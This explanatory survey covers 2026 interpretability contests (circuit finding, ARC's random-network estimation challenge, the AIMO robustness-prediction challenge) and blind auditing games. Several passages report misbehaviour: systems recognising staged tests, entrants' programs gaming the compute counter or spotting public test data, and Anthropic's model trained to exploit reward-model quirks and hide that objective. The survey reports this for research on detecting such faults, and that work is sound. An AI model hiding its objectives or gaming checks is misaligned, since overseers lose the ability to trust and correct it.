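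| Method | GPT-2, names (CPR) | Qwen 2.5, names (CPR) | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice (CPR) | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single fast method | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three fast methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Slow method with a fast start | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

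The combined entry raised the average CPR by 15% but did not improve CMD. The exact size of the CPR gain is uncertain because Arad and colleagues list slightly lower CPRs for the single method. Those lower figures match the ones Mondorf and colleagues give for the public test data.

A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model does. They exaggerate the model's behaviour, so they are poor descriptions of it. They must also be different from the circuits that earned the low CMD of 0.03 on the same model and task, because a curve that averages 2.43 lies at least 1.43 away from 1 on average. The circuits presumably differ because the connections that help the model most are not always the ones with the largest effect in either direction.

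A team led by Yaniv Nikankin, which included two of the organisers, worked on how to choose connections once each has an importance score. It recalculated the scores on resampled training data and dropped connections that seemed to help in some samples and hurt in others. The team's CMD scores on the names task were good, at 0.01 to 0.04 across the four models, but the best existing method already scored in the same range. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, the entry did much worse than the best existing method, scoring 0.45 against 0.14.

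The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. Its CMD on the names task was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen 2.5. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won and that the best one depends on the measure. They did not compare running times.

Three teams entered this track, so its results give little idea of what a larger field could have achieved. A fourth team entered only the other track, and eight of its nine members also belonged to Mondorf's team.

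### Faithful circuits that hardly overlap

A high faithfulness score would be more useful if only one circuit could get it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much the circuit found changes between runs. They applied the same family of fast methods to GPT-2 Small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion weights, on three simple language tasks. For each combination, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit on each.

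The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one, and it averaged 0.56. Two circuits with 18 connections each and 13 in common have about this overlap, since 13/(18 + 18 − 13) is 0.57. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

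Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On a task about choosing a later year, two versions of one method found circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so a contest would rate them almost equally. One circuit had 28 connections and the other had 10, but they shared only three, an overlap of 0.086.

Part of the variation comes from the model. Even when measured exactly in GPT-2, a connection's importance varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its average. The fast methods added enough error that the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8.

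They did not test the contest entries, and Nikankin's filter for inconsistent connections may well give more stable circuits. Their measure also treats all connections as equally important, so circuits that look very different might still share a stable core. But an engineer who wants to repair a fault by editing the responsible connections needs to know which of two equally faithful circuits to edit, and the contest's score does not help decide.

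### Finding a variable, or inventing one

The second track began with a claim that a model solves a task by computing a particular variable, such as whether an addition needs a carried 1. Entrants had to find the directions in the model's activations that represent this variable. They submitted a map that converts the activations into new coordinates, a second map that converts them back, and a list of the coordinates that hold the variable.

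Suppose a layer has two activations, *a* and *b*, and the map computes *u* = *a* + *b* and *v* = *a* − *b*. The entrant claims that *u* holds the carry. The organisers test this as follows:

1. They run the model on 13 + 24, which needs no carry. The activations are (3, 1), so *u* is 4 and *v* is 2.
2. They run it on 17 + 25, which does. The activations are (1, 5), so *u* is 6.
3. They go back to 13 + 24 and replace its *u* with 6 but keep its *v*. Converting back gives the activations (4, 2).
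4. They let the model finish. If *u* really holds the carry, the answer should change from 37 to 47, because only the tens digit depends on the carry.

The score is the share of such swaps that change the output as predicted. Unlike an ordinary linear probe, it tests whether the model uses the information.

The standard method learns a rotation of the activations, which is a linear map like the one in the example. The only team in this track added non-linear functions to its training. In Llama 3.1, the average score over the model's layers rose from 75% to 84% for the continent of a city, from 58% to 70% for its country, and from 63% to 72% for its language. It did not rise for the carry, where the old method scored 54% and the new one 53%.

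Arad and colleagues warn that these gains may be partly illusory. They cite work by Denis Sutter and others, who found that a sufficiently flexible map can locate almost any variable, including ones the model does not have. For example, a layer might store the numbers 13 and 24 but not have begun to add them. A flexible map could do the addition itself and output the carry as a coordinate. When the organisers set that coordinate to 1, the return map could replace the stored numbers with 18 and 29. Later layers would add these and output 47, as predicted, so the entry would get full marks for finding a variable that the layer never contained.

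Some evidence suggests that this did not happen here. A simpler, less flexible version of the team's method did about as well, and according to Arad and colleagues, the most flexible part of the method was active only during training. They still want further checks that the variables belong to the model. One such check would be to run the method on a network with random weights, which should not contain the variables.

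### The average output of a random network

The second contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, used networks with random weights. ARC, which also created the AlgZoo collection, ran it with the contest host AIcrowd from May to October 2026. Entrants wrote programs that read a network's weights and estimated its average output over random inputs.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the long-term aim as answering questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testing may not settle this, because a capable system might recognise a staged test and behave well in it. Random tests can also miss rare failures, a problem that Winer (2026) emphasises in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. If a system fails on one input in a million, 65,000 random tests will miss the failure 94%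 of the time. ARC hopes to calculate from the learned algorithm how often a catastrophic failure would occur, even if nobody has ever seen one.

The contest's network consists of layers of ReLU units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs to the first layer are random numbers from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

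For a single unit with one such input and a weight of 1, the average output has an exact formula, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Without the formula, someone could estimate the average from the outputs for 10,000 random inputs. Those outputs would have a standard deviation of about 0.584, so the standard error of the average would be 0.584/√10,000, or about 0.006, and the estimate would usually fall between 0.387 and 0.411. The formula gives the exact answer in one step, whereas cutting the sampling error to a tenth would take 100 times as many samples.

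### Why depth defeats the formula

The formula works because the unit's input follows a bell curve. Second-layer units take in the outputs of first-layer ReLU units, which are never negative and are often exactly 0, so their combination need not follow one. For example, if a second-layer unit receives the output of one first-layer unit minus the output of another, and the two have independent random inputs, the difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.826. If that difference followed a bell curve, the second-layer unit's average output would be 0.826 × 0.399, or 0.329. The true average is 0.282, so the formula's estimate is 17% too high.

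The error is much smaller in a wide network, where each unit adds up hundreds of inputs and the total is close to a bell curve. ARC's own method also tracks the remaining differences from a bell curve by passing a statistical summary from layer to layer. The summary includes the averages, the correlations between units, and higher-order terms for features such as lopsidedness. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that this method gives more accurate estimates than sampling for wide networks, "without running the model even once".

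Each layer's summary contains small errors, which carry over into the next layer's. Tracking more terms quickly becomes impractical, because a layer of 256 units has about 17 million combinations of three units and 4.3 billion of four. *A technique census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), collected the measurements that entrants had published. In these, the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 in four-layer networks to 1.3 in 32-layer networks. The fourth-order version needed more than 122 gigabytes of memory at 32 layers.

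### A compute limit and two kinds of prize

Unlimited sampling would give an almost perfect answer, so the organisers limited the number of arithmetic operations. In both main phases, the limit was enough for about 65,000 runs of the network. A program called flopscope counted the operations, so entrants with faster hardware had no advantage.

AIcrowd's contest page defines the score as the average squared error in the last layer, multiplied by the share of the compute limit that the entry used. This multiplier cannot fall below 0.5, which prevents an inaccurate program from winning by using very little compute. An entry with a squared error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ that uses 80% of the limit scores 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. For the final ranking, the organisers run each team's chosen entry on networks that nobody has seen.

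Despite the contest's name, entrants could use black-box methods. ARC allowed them because it ultimately wants whichever method performs best, and it strongly expected the best methods to use no sampling. Admitting black-box entries tested that expectation and made the comparison stricter than in BlackboxNLP, where entries competed only with other ways of finding circuits.

Phase 1 offered $50,000 in total, including $10,000 for an algorithmic contribution. Phase 2 offered $80,000 for the three best scores and $20,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC reads entrants' technical reports and awards the contribution prize, at its own discretion, to the method that most improves its understanding of the problem. It is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, or indecipherable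 code. An entry with a mediocre score could therefore in principle win this prize.

### Sampling wins Phase 1

In the warm-up round, the networks had eight hidden layers and the best entries seemed to extend ARC's method. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, and the organisers acknowledge in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations on sampling. The table gives public Phase 1 scores from jamesrahenry's survey, in units of 10⁻⁷, where lower is better.

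| Approach | Score |
|---|---|
| New analytic method (Team Puffi) | 16.5 |
| Bell-curve formula, layer by layer | 8.6–9.3 |
| Plain random sampling | 6.5 |
| Sampling only where the outcome is uncertain (Team SOX) | 1.55 |
| Evenly spread inputs (kaileh57) | 0.97 |
| Evenly spread inputs with an analytic correction (Team Puffi) | 0.91 |

The entries with evenly spread inputs relied on the fact that these networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. For example, the output for (3, 4) is exactly five times the output for (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but a length of 1. A program can therefore calculate the effect of an input's length exactly and spend its runs on different directions. Random directions leave some regions crowded and others empty, so several teams used a known set of 66,048 directions spread almost perfectly evenly. In a test by Team Puffi,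 random inputs had nearly three times the squared error of the full set. Another entrant, kaileh57, proved that, in the limit of very wide networks, no fixed set of the same size with non-negative weights could reduce the expected error by more than about 0.02%.

Most of the leading published entries also read the weights, and analysis of the network helped most as an aid to sampling. Team SOX's program used a quick calculation to find units that are almost always off, which it could ignore, and units that are almost always on, which it could treat exactly. It then used its samples on the rest. Team Puffi used an analytic estimate at the ninth layer to correct the sampled answer at the last layer, which reduced the squared error by about 18%.

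Team Puffi's purely analytic method illustrates why ARC needed a second prize. Its public score is poor, but on a matched set of networks its squared error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method. That error was still about eight times as large as the error of the team's sampling method.

The survey covers only what entrants chose to publish. One entrant counted 864 submissions with better scores than his own, almost all of them undocumented. The top two entries on the public leaderboard scored 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The better score was about 1,000 times better than Team Puffi's. Both entries disappeared when the organisers rescored the phase, and jamesrahenry found no public explanation.

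Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. According to a participant, AIcrowd had planned to announce winners on 15 November, but it does not appear to have announced any for either phase by early December. The organisers had changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units, partly to make ARC's type of method more competitive. This suits ARC's research, but if an analytic method wins Phase 2, the result will be little evidence about how such methods perform on deep, narrow networks. In AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), ARC predicted that its approach would probably beat evenly spread sampling in the long run. It planned to improve the approach by using more computation on the directions in which activations vary most.

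The Phase 1 outcome fits poorly with ARC's larger aim. Evenly spread inputs improve the estimate of an average but help little with a failure on one input in a million, because at least one of the inputs still has to trigger it. The networks were also untrained, so they had no faults in the ordinary sense. Hilton calls random networks part of the "base case" and expects moving to trained ones to be much harder.

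### Cheating the counter

An entrant who could run the network ten times as often as the counter recorded would cut the squared error to a tenth without a better method. ARC warned in its announcement that the counter was "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts held in the computer's memory, and made entrants responsible for making sure their programs did not do this.

Phase 1 also had a less obvious gap, because programs could do calculations outside flopscope. The organisers counted these by elapsed time at a deliberately unfavourable rate, but a fast enough routine might still be counted as using less computation than it would inside flopscope. In the forum thread *Will the private re-evaluation verify instrumented share?*, the organisers ruled that ordinary bookkeeping was legitimate but that they could disqualify an entry deliberately built around uncounted arithmetic.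 For Phase 2 they required all computation to go through flopscope and banned compiled code, parallel threads and any interference with the counter. Automatic checks examine every submission, and a person reviews the cases they cannot settle.

Entrants can also exploit the test data. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant pointed out an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. A program that recognised the public networks and looked up stored answers might behave like this. The organisers replied that they ran every entry on 50 public and 50 private networks to compare the results. It is unclear whether the entry was one of the two they later removed. The final run on new networks should make stored answers useless, but would not expose a false operation count.

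### Entries written by AI

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models as much as they liked, and one purpose of the contest was to see how well AI could do on a well-defined score. Entrants did not have to understand their own code to win a score prize. For the contribution prize, they had to disclose how much of the code and text a model had written and label as guesswork any explanation they had not checked.

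Nobody has published figures on how many entries AI wrote. In the discussion of jamesrahenry's survey, one participant wrote that AI agents "did the bulk of the work" and suspected that the agents had skipped much of the research they were supposed to read. The survey was also partly the work of a language model.

The Alignment Research Center wrote in its announcement that language models were rapidly getting better at problems with a well-defined score, and that using them on such problems now seemed a possible way to make progress on some of its own core problems. It was unsure whether it could learn anything general from strong entries that a model had mostly written. Success on well-defined problems would not show that AI agents can find a fault nobody has described.

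ARC had also hoped to give AI systems a formal target for its wider research. It believes that for any calculation with random inputs, some method that analyses the calculation can estimate the average output at least as well as sampling. This claim is hard to give to an AI system because "analyses" has no exact definition here. ARC therefore made a stricter, fully formal conjecture that such a method can always beat sampling by a small margin. The squared error of sampling with *n* samples is proportional to 1/*n*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The conjecture required a method whose squared errors have a finite sum.

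Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the version of the conjecture they had been working on. They verified its counterexample in the proof checker Lean. ARC's researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year on the problem, which Hilton and colleagues now consider a strategic mistake, mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

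The formal target also shared a flaw with the contest, in that a method could succeed without analyzing the calculation. Sampling with evenly spread inputs often beats random sampling by the required margin. An AI system told to search for methods that meet the target could therefore return a better way of sampling, as the entrants in Phase 1 did.

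## The AIMO contest on predicting fragile answers

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which ran in the second half of 2026, tested entrants on the ordinary behaviour of trained models, with no planted faults. In each case, a reasoning model (a language model that writes out its working before it answers) had solved an olympiad mathematics problem. Entrants had to predict whether the model would still succeed on altered versions of the problem. The contest called the model's answer "robust" if it would and "spurious" if it would not.

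The contest grew out of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a prize contest for AI systems that solve new olympiad problems, which attracted more than 4,000 teams in 2026. NeurIPS (2026) lists the interpretability challenge among its 16 accepted competitions for the year. In their proposal, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) point out that a correct final answer does not show whether a model reasoned soundly or used a shortcut that happened to work. They give the example of an education company choosing between models with similar benchmark scores but different reliability.

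Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, another NeurIPS 2026 contest, also uses natural behaviour. Entrants predict whether an AI system answered a benchmark question correctly. In the AIMO contest, the original answer is always correct, so entrants have to predict a weakness that the answer does not show.

### Seven ways to alter a problem

The organisers, who include olympiad-level mathematicians, write a template for each problem, with blanks for the numbers and a short program that follows the steps of the solution. This lets them produce new versions with known answers. In one published template, the solver is given the three sides of a triangle and must write a certain length as a fraction in lowest terms, then add the numerator and denominator. For sides of 10, 12 and 4, the program gives a length of 650/497, so the answer is 1,147.

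They also list seven kinds of alteration. The table applies them to an invented problem: "Rectangle ABCD has a perimeter of 20 and an area of 24. How long is its longer side?" The answer is 6.

| Alteration | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | "Find the longer side of rectangle ABCD, whose area is 24 and perimeter 20." |
| Rename | Call the rectangle WXYZ. |
| Domain | "Two numbers add up to 10 and have a product of 24. What is the larger one?" |
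| Distract | Add that the rectangle is blue. |
| Typos | Write "rectagle" and "perimiter". |
| Expert perturbation | Add that a square would also count as a rectangle. |
| Expert no-solution | Add that both sides are odd whole numbers. |

The first six alterations leave the answer at 6. The last makes the problem impossible, because the sides are 6 and 4, and the model should report that no solution exists. The proposal's example of this alteration was removing a necessary premise. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) explain in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, a report on their own entry, that the organisers instead added a contradictory premise in the contest.

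### From accuracy drops to labels

For each model and problem, the organisers measure how often the model is right on the original and on each of seven kinds of altered version. They label only cases in which the model always solves the original. The label depends on the largest drop in accuracy on any of the seven alterations. A drop of at most 10 percentage points means "robust", a drop of at least 25 means "spurious", and anything in between gets no label. Ishraq and colleagues checked this rule against all 82 cases the organisers had published, of which 71 had labels.

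In a real example from the proposal, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the triangle problem every time in its original form but only 60% of the time after rephrasing. Under the contest's rule, this 40-point drop makes the case spurious, however well the model did on the other six alterations.

Štefánik and colleagues originally proposed treating each alteration as a separate case and failing a model only if it got most of the altered versions wrong. Under that rule, GPT-5.2 would have counted as robust to rephrasing. As of May 2026, the contest's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describes another version, in which entrants pick the robust model from each pair. The final rule catches moderate weaknesses that the original rule would miss, but it merges seven questions into one label.

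An engineer who has the altered problems can run the model on them. Prediction is useful when nobody has written the altered problems, or when running the model on all of them would take too long. Writing the expert alterations in particular requires someone who understands the original problem.

### Smaller and stricter than planned

The contest had two tracks. The Small Models Track covered four public models with 4 to 8 billion weights, one each from the Qwen, Skywork, Olmo and DeepSeek series. The organisers intended it for methods that take a lot of compute to train, such as sparse autoencoders. The Main Track added gpt-oss-120b, a larger public model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. Entrants could use weights, activations, word probabilities or any black-box measurement.

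The table compares the plans of May 2026 with the contest that Ishraq and colleagues entered.

| | Proposal | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | At least 8 | 5, one of them at three settings |
| Labelled training cases | About 1,200 | 71 |
| Final test | 30 problems, about 240 cases | 30–50 new problems |
| Computing limit | 1 hour per problem on eight graphics processors | 160 seconds per problem on one |
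| Extra labelled data for the same alterations | Banned | Allowed |

Entrants could apply for computing support while they developed their methods. The proposal offered up to 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 processors, and the website offered up to 128 of them at once. But the finished program had to run on the organisers' servers, without an internet connection and within the time limit. Its allowance there was 1/180 of the processor time first proposed. At 100 tokens a second, a model needs 200 seconds to write 20,000 tokens of working, so the limit favoured methods that read the model's activations before it starts to answer.

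Ishraq and colleagues also found that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, expanded to 218 gigabytes when loaded in the published test software, but the processor had only 95 gigabytes of memory. The organisers state in their instructions that the model fits. The team gave up on reading its activations and submitted one fixed answer for each level of effort. Those answers covered 11 of the 21 cases on the Main Track's leaderboard, so this entry did not test white-box methods on the contest's largest model.

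### Two baselines

Before the contest, the organisers tried two simple methods on the DeepSeek model. A linear probe on the activations at the last input token had an accuracy of up to 58.4%, and a classifier based on signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned had an accuracy of up to 69.2%. Guessing gives 50%. The reported margins of error were wide, at 7.5 and 10.1 points respectively.

Ishraq and colleagues argue that the probe's score comes mostly from picking the best layer after the fact. The organisers trained a probe at every layer of the model and reported the best layer's result. Accuracy averaged 50.1% across the layers. When Ishraq and colleagues chose the layer on one part of the data and scored it on another, accuracy was 55.2%.

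To see how large this effect can be, suppose 37 probes all guess at random on 140 cases. Each score has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and the highest of 37 independent scores averages about 59%, roughly 2.1 standard deviations above 50%. Neighbouring layers of a real model give similar scores, so the inflation would be smaller. The criticism does not apply to the confidence signal, which had the better score.

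### One label per problem

The organisers wanted to know which models solve a given problem robustly. In the published data, the choice of model made almost no difference. In all 20 pairs where two of the four small models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed. After Ishraq and colleagues added gpt-oss-120b, the labels also agreed on all 11 problems where they could compare models. Giving every case the majority label for its problem would match 70 of the 71 published labels (98.6%). Ishraq and colleagues conclude that robustness here behaves like a property of the problem.

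The labelling rule may exaggerate the agreement. If one model's accuracy falls by 30 points and another's by 20, the second case gets no label, so the difference between the models disappears from the data. The data also exclude problems that one of the models does not always solve. The 20 pairs are not independent, since three models on one problem make three pairs.

Ishraq and colleagues tried to make more labels with the organisers' procedure. The new labels agreed poorly with the official ones and failed quality checks that the team had set in advance, so the team did not use them. Only 37 of the 96 problems received the same label for every model and setting, but because of these failures, that is weak evidence that models differ more than the official labels imply.

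If labels depend on the problem rather than the model, the contest's final test is less informative than its planned size suggests. The organisers expected 240 cases, from eight models on 30 problems. If those cases were independent, an entry with a long-run accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. If all eight models share a label on each problem, only 30 labels are independent, and the standard error could be as high as 8 points.

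### Failing to notice an impossible problem

The no-solution alteration seems to decide more labels than any other. In the organisers' sample of olympiad problems, Ishraq and colleagues found it decisive in 43% of cases across eight AI systems, while superficial changes such as typos were decisive in 10% or less. These figures come from only seven problems, and 43% is less than half, so the team's statement that the contradictory premise "mostly" decides the labels is a little too strong. The proposal's own examples also suggest that the no-solution alteration matters most. They list nine drops in accuracy, but the model always solved the original problem in only three of them, and two of those three involved the no-solution alteration.

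Ishraq and colleagues also tested two of the contest's models on competition problems to which other researchers had added contradictions. Skywork did not report the contradiction in any of 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Qwen usually kept reasoning until it reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. The organisers allow up to 100,000, so some of Qwen's attempts might have ended better in the contest.

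One possible cause is that a model doesn't check an extra premise carefully when it recognises the problem. In another experiment, Qwen noticed 23% of contradictions in the fifth of problems whose wording it found most familiar and 39% in the least familiar fifth. Part of this difference came from problem length. When the researchers compared problems of similar length, the remaining link between familiarity and noticing contradictions was too weak to distinguish from chance.

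Answering an impossible question as if it were possible is a real fault that nobody planted, but it is not necessarily evidence of a shortcut on the original problem. A model could solve the rectangle problem by sound algebra and still overlook the words "both sides are odd". The single label does not distinguish a shortcut from an overlooked premise. Someone who wants a trustworthy mathematics tutor would care about both, but might fix overlooked premises by instructing the model to check them.

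### Reading difficulty from activations

Since the label seemed to depend on the problem, Ishraq and colleagues looked for a property of problems that they could measure without robustness labels. They chose difficulty, because the published robust cases tended to have shorter working. Their "difficulty probe" works as follows:

1. Qwen solves 497 other olympiad problems twice each. The number of tokens it writes, up to a cap of 32,768, serves as the measure of difficulty.
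2. Each of the four small models reads the text of these problems once, and the program averages its activations over the text at every layer.
3. A linear probe at each layer learns to predict the logarithm of Qwen's token count. The program averages the predictions from all the layers.
4. For a new problem, the program answers "robust" if the predicted difficulty is below a threshold for that model, and "spurious" otherwise.

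Suppose the program predicts 10.1 for a problem, or about 24,000 tokens. That is below Qwen's threshold of 10.39 (about 32,000 tokens), so the program classifies the answer as robust. With Skywork's threshold of 9.97 (about 21,000 tokens), it would classify the answer as spurious.

The team derived these thresholds from leaderboard scores. On the Small Models Track, answering "spurious" for every case scored 7 out of 14. Changing the answer to "robust" for Qwen's cases only scored 8, so Qwen had one more robust case than spurious ones. The same change scored 8 for DeepSeek and 6 each for Skywork and Olmo. From 17 scores, the team worked out that Qwen had five cases and the others three each. Qwen therefore had three robust cases and two spurious ones, and the team set Qwen's threshold so that 60% of the 36 published problems fell below it.

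This gives no information about the final test, which uses new problems, and it may be misleading. Going by the leaderboard, a third of Skywork's and Olmo's cases were robust, but in the published labels the shares are 67% for Skywork and 78% for Olmo. If the final test resembles the published cases, the thresholds for these two models are too strict. It is also odd for models to need different thresholds if they share the same label on every problem.

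### Scores on 14 and 21 cases

The table gives the number of correct predictions on the two leaderboards and on the 34 published labels for small models. "Familiarity" is the probability a model assigns to the words of the problem.

| Method | Small Models, of 14 | Main, of 21 | Published, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed answer per model | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Length of the problem text | – | 12 | 24 |
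| Familiarity | 8–9 | 13 | – |
| Difficulty probe | 10 | 14 | 28 |

The leaderboards have too few cases to separate these methods reliably. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 10 out of 14 right about 9% of the time, and at least 14 out of 21 about as often. The organisers expected 20 to 40 good submissions. If 20 entrants tossed coins, at least one would match or beat the difficulty probe's score on the small leaderboard 85% of the time.

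In one of the team's earlier attempts, its tests on the published labels were a poor guide to the hidden results. Under the original rules, programs received each model's problems in a batch and could rank them against each other. The method that had looked best, a variant of familiarity with an AUC of 0.87, got only 4 of the 14 hidden cases right. Plain familiarity had failed the team's own test but got 10 right, and 12 once the team added what it had learned about each model's share of robust cases. On 15 October, ten days before the deadline on the website, the organisers switched to giving programs one problem at a time. This made ranking impossible, and plain familiarity fell back to 9, the same score as giving fixed answers.

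The 34 published cases are only slightly stronger evidence. The probe beat problem length by four cases, or 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 26. Ishraq and colleagues had also used these cases to decide that easier problems should count as robust, so the cases were not a fresh test. The interval for the AUC of problem length, 0.22 to 0.94, is so wide that it is almost uninformative.

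### Whether the prediction needs the model's internals

The organisers assumed that a model's outward behaviour on the original problem would usually not be enough to predict its robustness, but admitted in a footnote that this was "just an assumption". Ishraq and colleagues credit their gain to the activations, because the probe and the length method differed only in the signal they used. But length is a weak baseline, and when they replaced the activations with counts of the words in each problem, the AUC on the published cases fell only from 0.883 to 0.871. The word counts were much worse at predicting how long Qwen would reason about new problems, with a correlation of 0.60 against about 0.78 for the activations. The activations therefore hold more information about difficulty than the word counts do, though 34 labels are too few to show that this helps to predict robustness.

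Results for gpt-oss-120b also raise doubts. Ishraq and colleagues had no access to the model's activations, so they tried Qwen's probe on its 37 published cases. The probe predicted 26 correctly, compared with 25 for fixed answers and 27 for predictions based on problem length. It ranked the cases better than length did, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.76. One model's activations can plausibly help predict another model's label if the label depends on the problem rather than the model, but then the prediction reveals little about the model being examined.

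*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit when predicting whether a model's answer would be correct. Before the model stated its answer, a probe on its activations had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on the words of the question and the start of the working. A fine-tuned language model given the same text was a stronger baseline, and the paper concluded that predictions from activations did not outperform all predictions from text in comparisons across questions.

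Ishraq and colleagues also tested whether Qwen uses the information that the probe reads. They pushed its activations at one layer in the direction of greater or lesser difficulty. If the length of Qwen's working followed the probe's reading, it should have been 30% to 45% greater after a push toward greater difficulty than after a push toward lesser difficulty, but the two lengths were almost identical. A stronger push or one spread over more directions might have changed the length, but the experiment gives no sign that the probe had found a cause of Qwen's behaviour.

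### A relation that reverses on other problems

The rule that easier problems get robust answers failed on a second dataset. The organisers had also published labels for DeepSeek on 137 problems from MATH, an older collection of school competition problems. On these, the probe's AUC was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.45. An AUC below 0.5 means the harder problems more often got robust answers.

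Ishraq and colleagues attributed most of the reversal to how the organisers had altered the problems. On MATH, moving a problem to a different domain usually decided its label. The organisers had done this to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest, so easy problems had more chances to fail. Among the 39 problems without this alteration, the easier ones were again more robust. The team chose this subset after seeing the reversal, so they consider the explanation plausible but unproven. The organisers had also used an older labelling rule for MATH.

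The same probe on the same model can look excellent or worse than useless depending on which alterations the organisers applied. In the trojan contests, the organisers' choices about how to plant the trojans affected scores similarly. When a contest uses natural behaviour, organisers don't have to invent a fault, but they still choose which tests will reveal one.

The team openly reports its failures, including 20 rejected hypotheses. Methods trained on the MATH labels performed close to chance on the olympiad problems, with AUCs between 0.43 and 0.62. Most of the team's tests had about a 50% chance or less of detecting an effect of the size it observed, because they needed 63 to 320 labelled cases and only 33 to 61 were available. The team may therefore have discarded better methods.

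### Awaiting the final results

As of early December 2026, the organisers do not appear to have answered these criticisms or published the final results. They had planned to release the final ranking on 1 December, and the contest's workshop is due on 11 December. No other entrant's report appears to be public.

Štefánik and colleagues promised separate results for each alteration, each model, and published and unpublished problems, with statistical tests of the differences between entries. Because each label now combines all seven alterations, a useful breakdown would have to show which alteration determined each label. If some entries do well even when the contradictory-premise alteration is excluded, they have predicted more than whether a model checks a problem's premises.

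## Blind exercises between teams that plant faults and teams that look for them

Entrants in the AIMO contest knew which weakness they had to predict, but an engineer who checks a new language model often doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Blind exercises imitate the engineer's situation. A red team trains a fault into a model, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the fault is.

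Blinding removes an advantage that entrants had in the SaTML contest, where they knew 12 of the triggers in advance. It also prevents investigators from searching a long list of outputs for the few that match a known answer. A tool gets credit only if investigators use it to reach the right conclusion.

### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known exercise of this kind in March 2025 and called it an auditing game. It concerned a possible side effect of ordinary training. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that scores the language model's answers in place of a human judge. If the reward model has a quirk, the language model may learn to exploit that quirk instead of giving people better answers.

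VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how the red team taught a version of Claude that reward models had 52 quirks, all invented, such as scoring any recipe higher if it included chocolate. The team trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, and then to conceal this objective when asked about it. Its answers still showed odd habits. To win, a blue team had to find the single motive behind these habits, not just spot the habits themselves.

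Four blue teams of researchers spent a few days examining the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model text and receive replies through an API, and it did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

One successful technique was to make the model write the user's next message, which sometimes revealed its objective. The red team had trained it to keep the objective secret only when it wrote the assistant's side of a conversation. Using sparse autoencoders, researchers also found that features related to the objective became active even on innocent questions.

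### What four teams and one model can establish

The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the fourth team had neither, so the result cannot show which of the two mattered. It is also weak evidence that access mattered at all. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with only the API.

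The game proves that people can find a concealed objective without knowing the answer beforehand, at least in one model whose training data they can read. Three successes out of three don't prove that such investigations usually work, because if each team had only a 37% chance, all three would still succeed about one time in 20.

Anthropic could not repeat the game with the same people, because they knew the answer, and it could not recruit enough experts for a large sample. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results from AI agents that played the game instead. An agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last. A single agent won 13% of the time and often got stuck on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Some of that gain may come from making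 more attempts, since four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time.

The agents needed both interpretability tools and a search of the training data to win. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the earlier tools worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour to the data that caused it, so the investigation depended on documents the red team had written. A natural fault may come from extremely rare data, or from no particular data at all.

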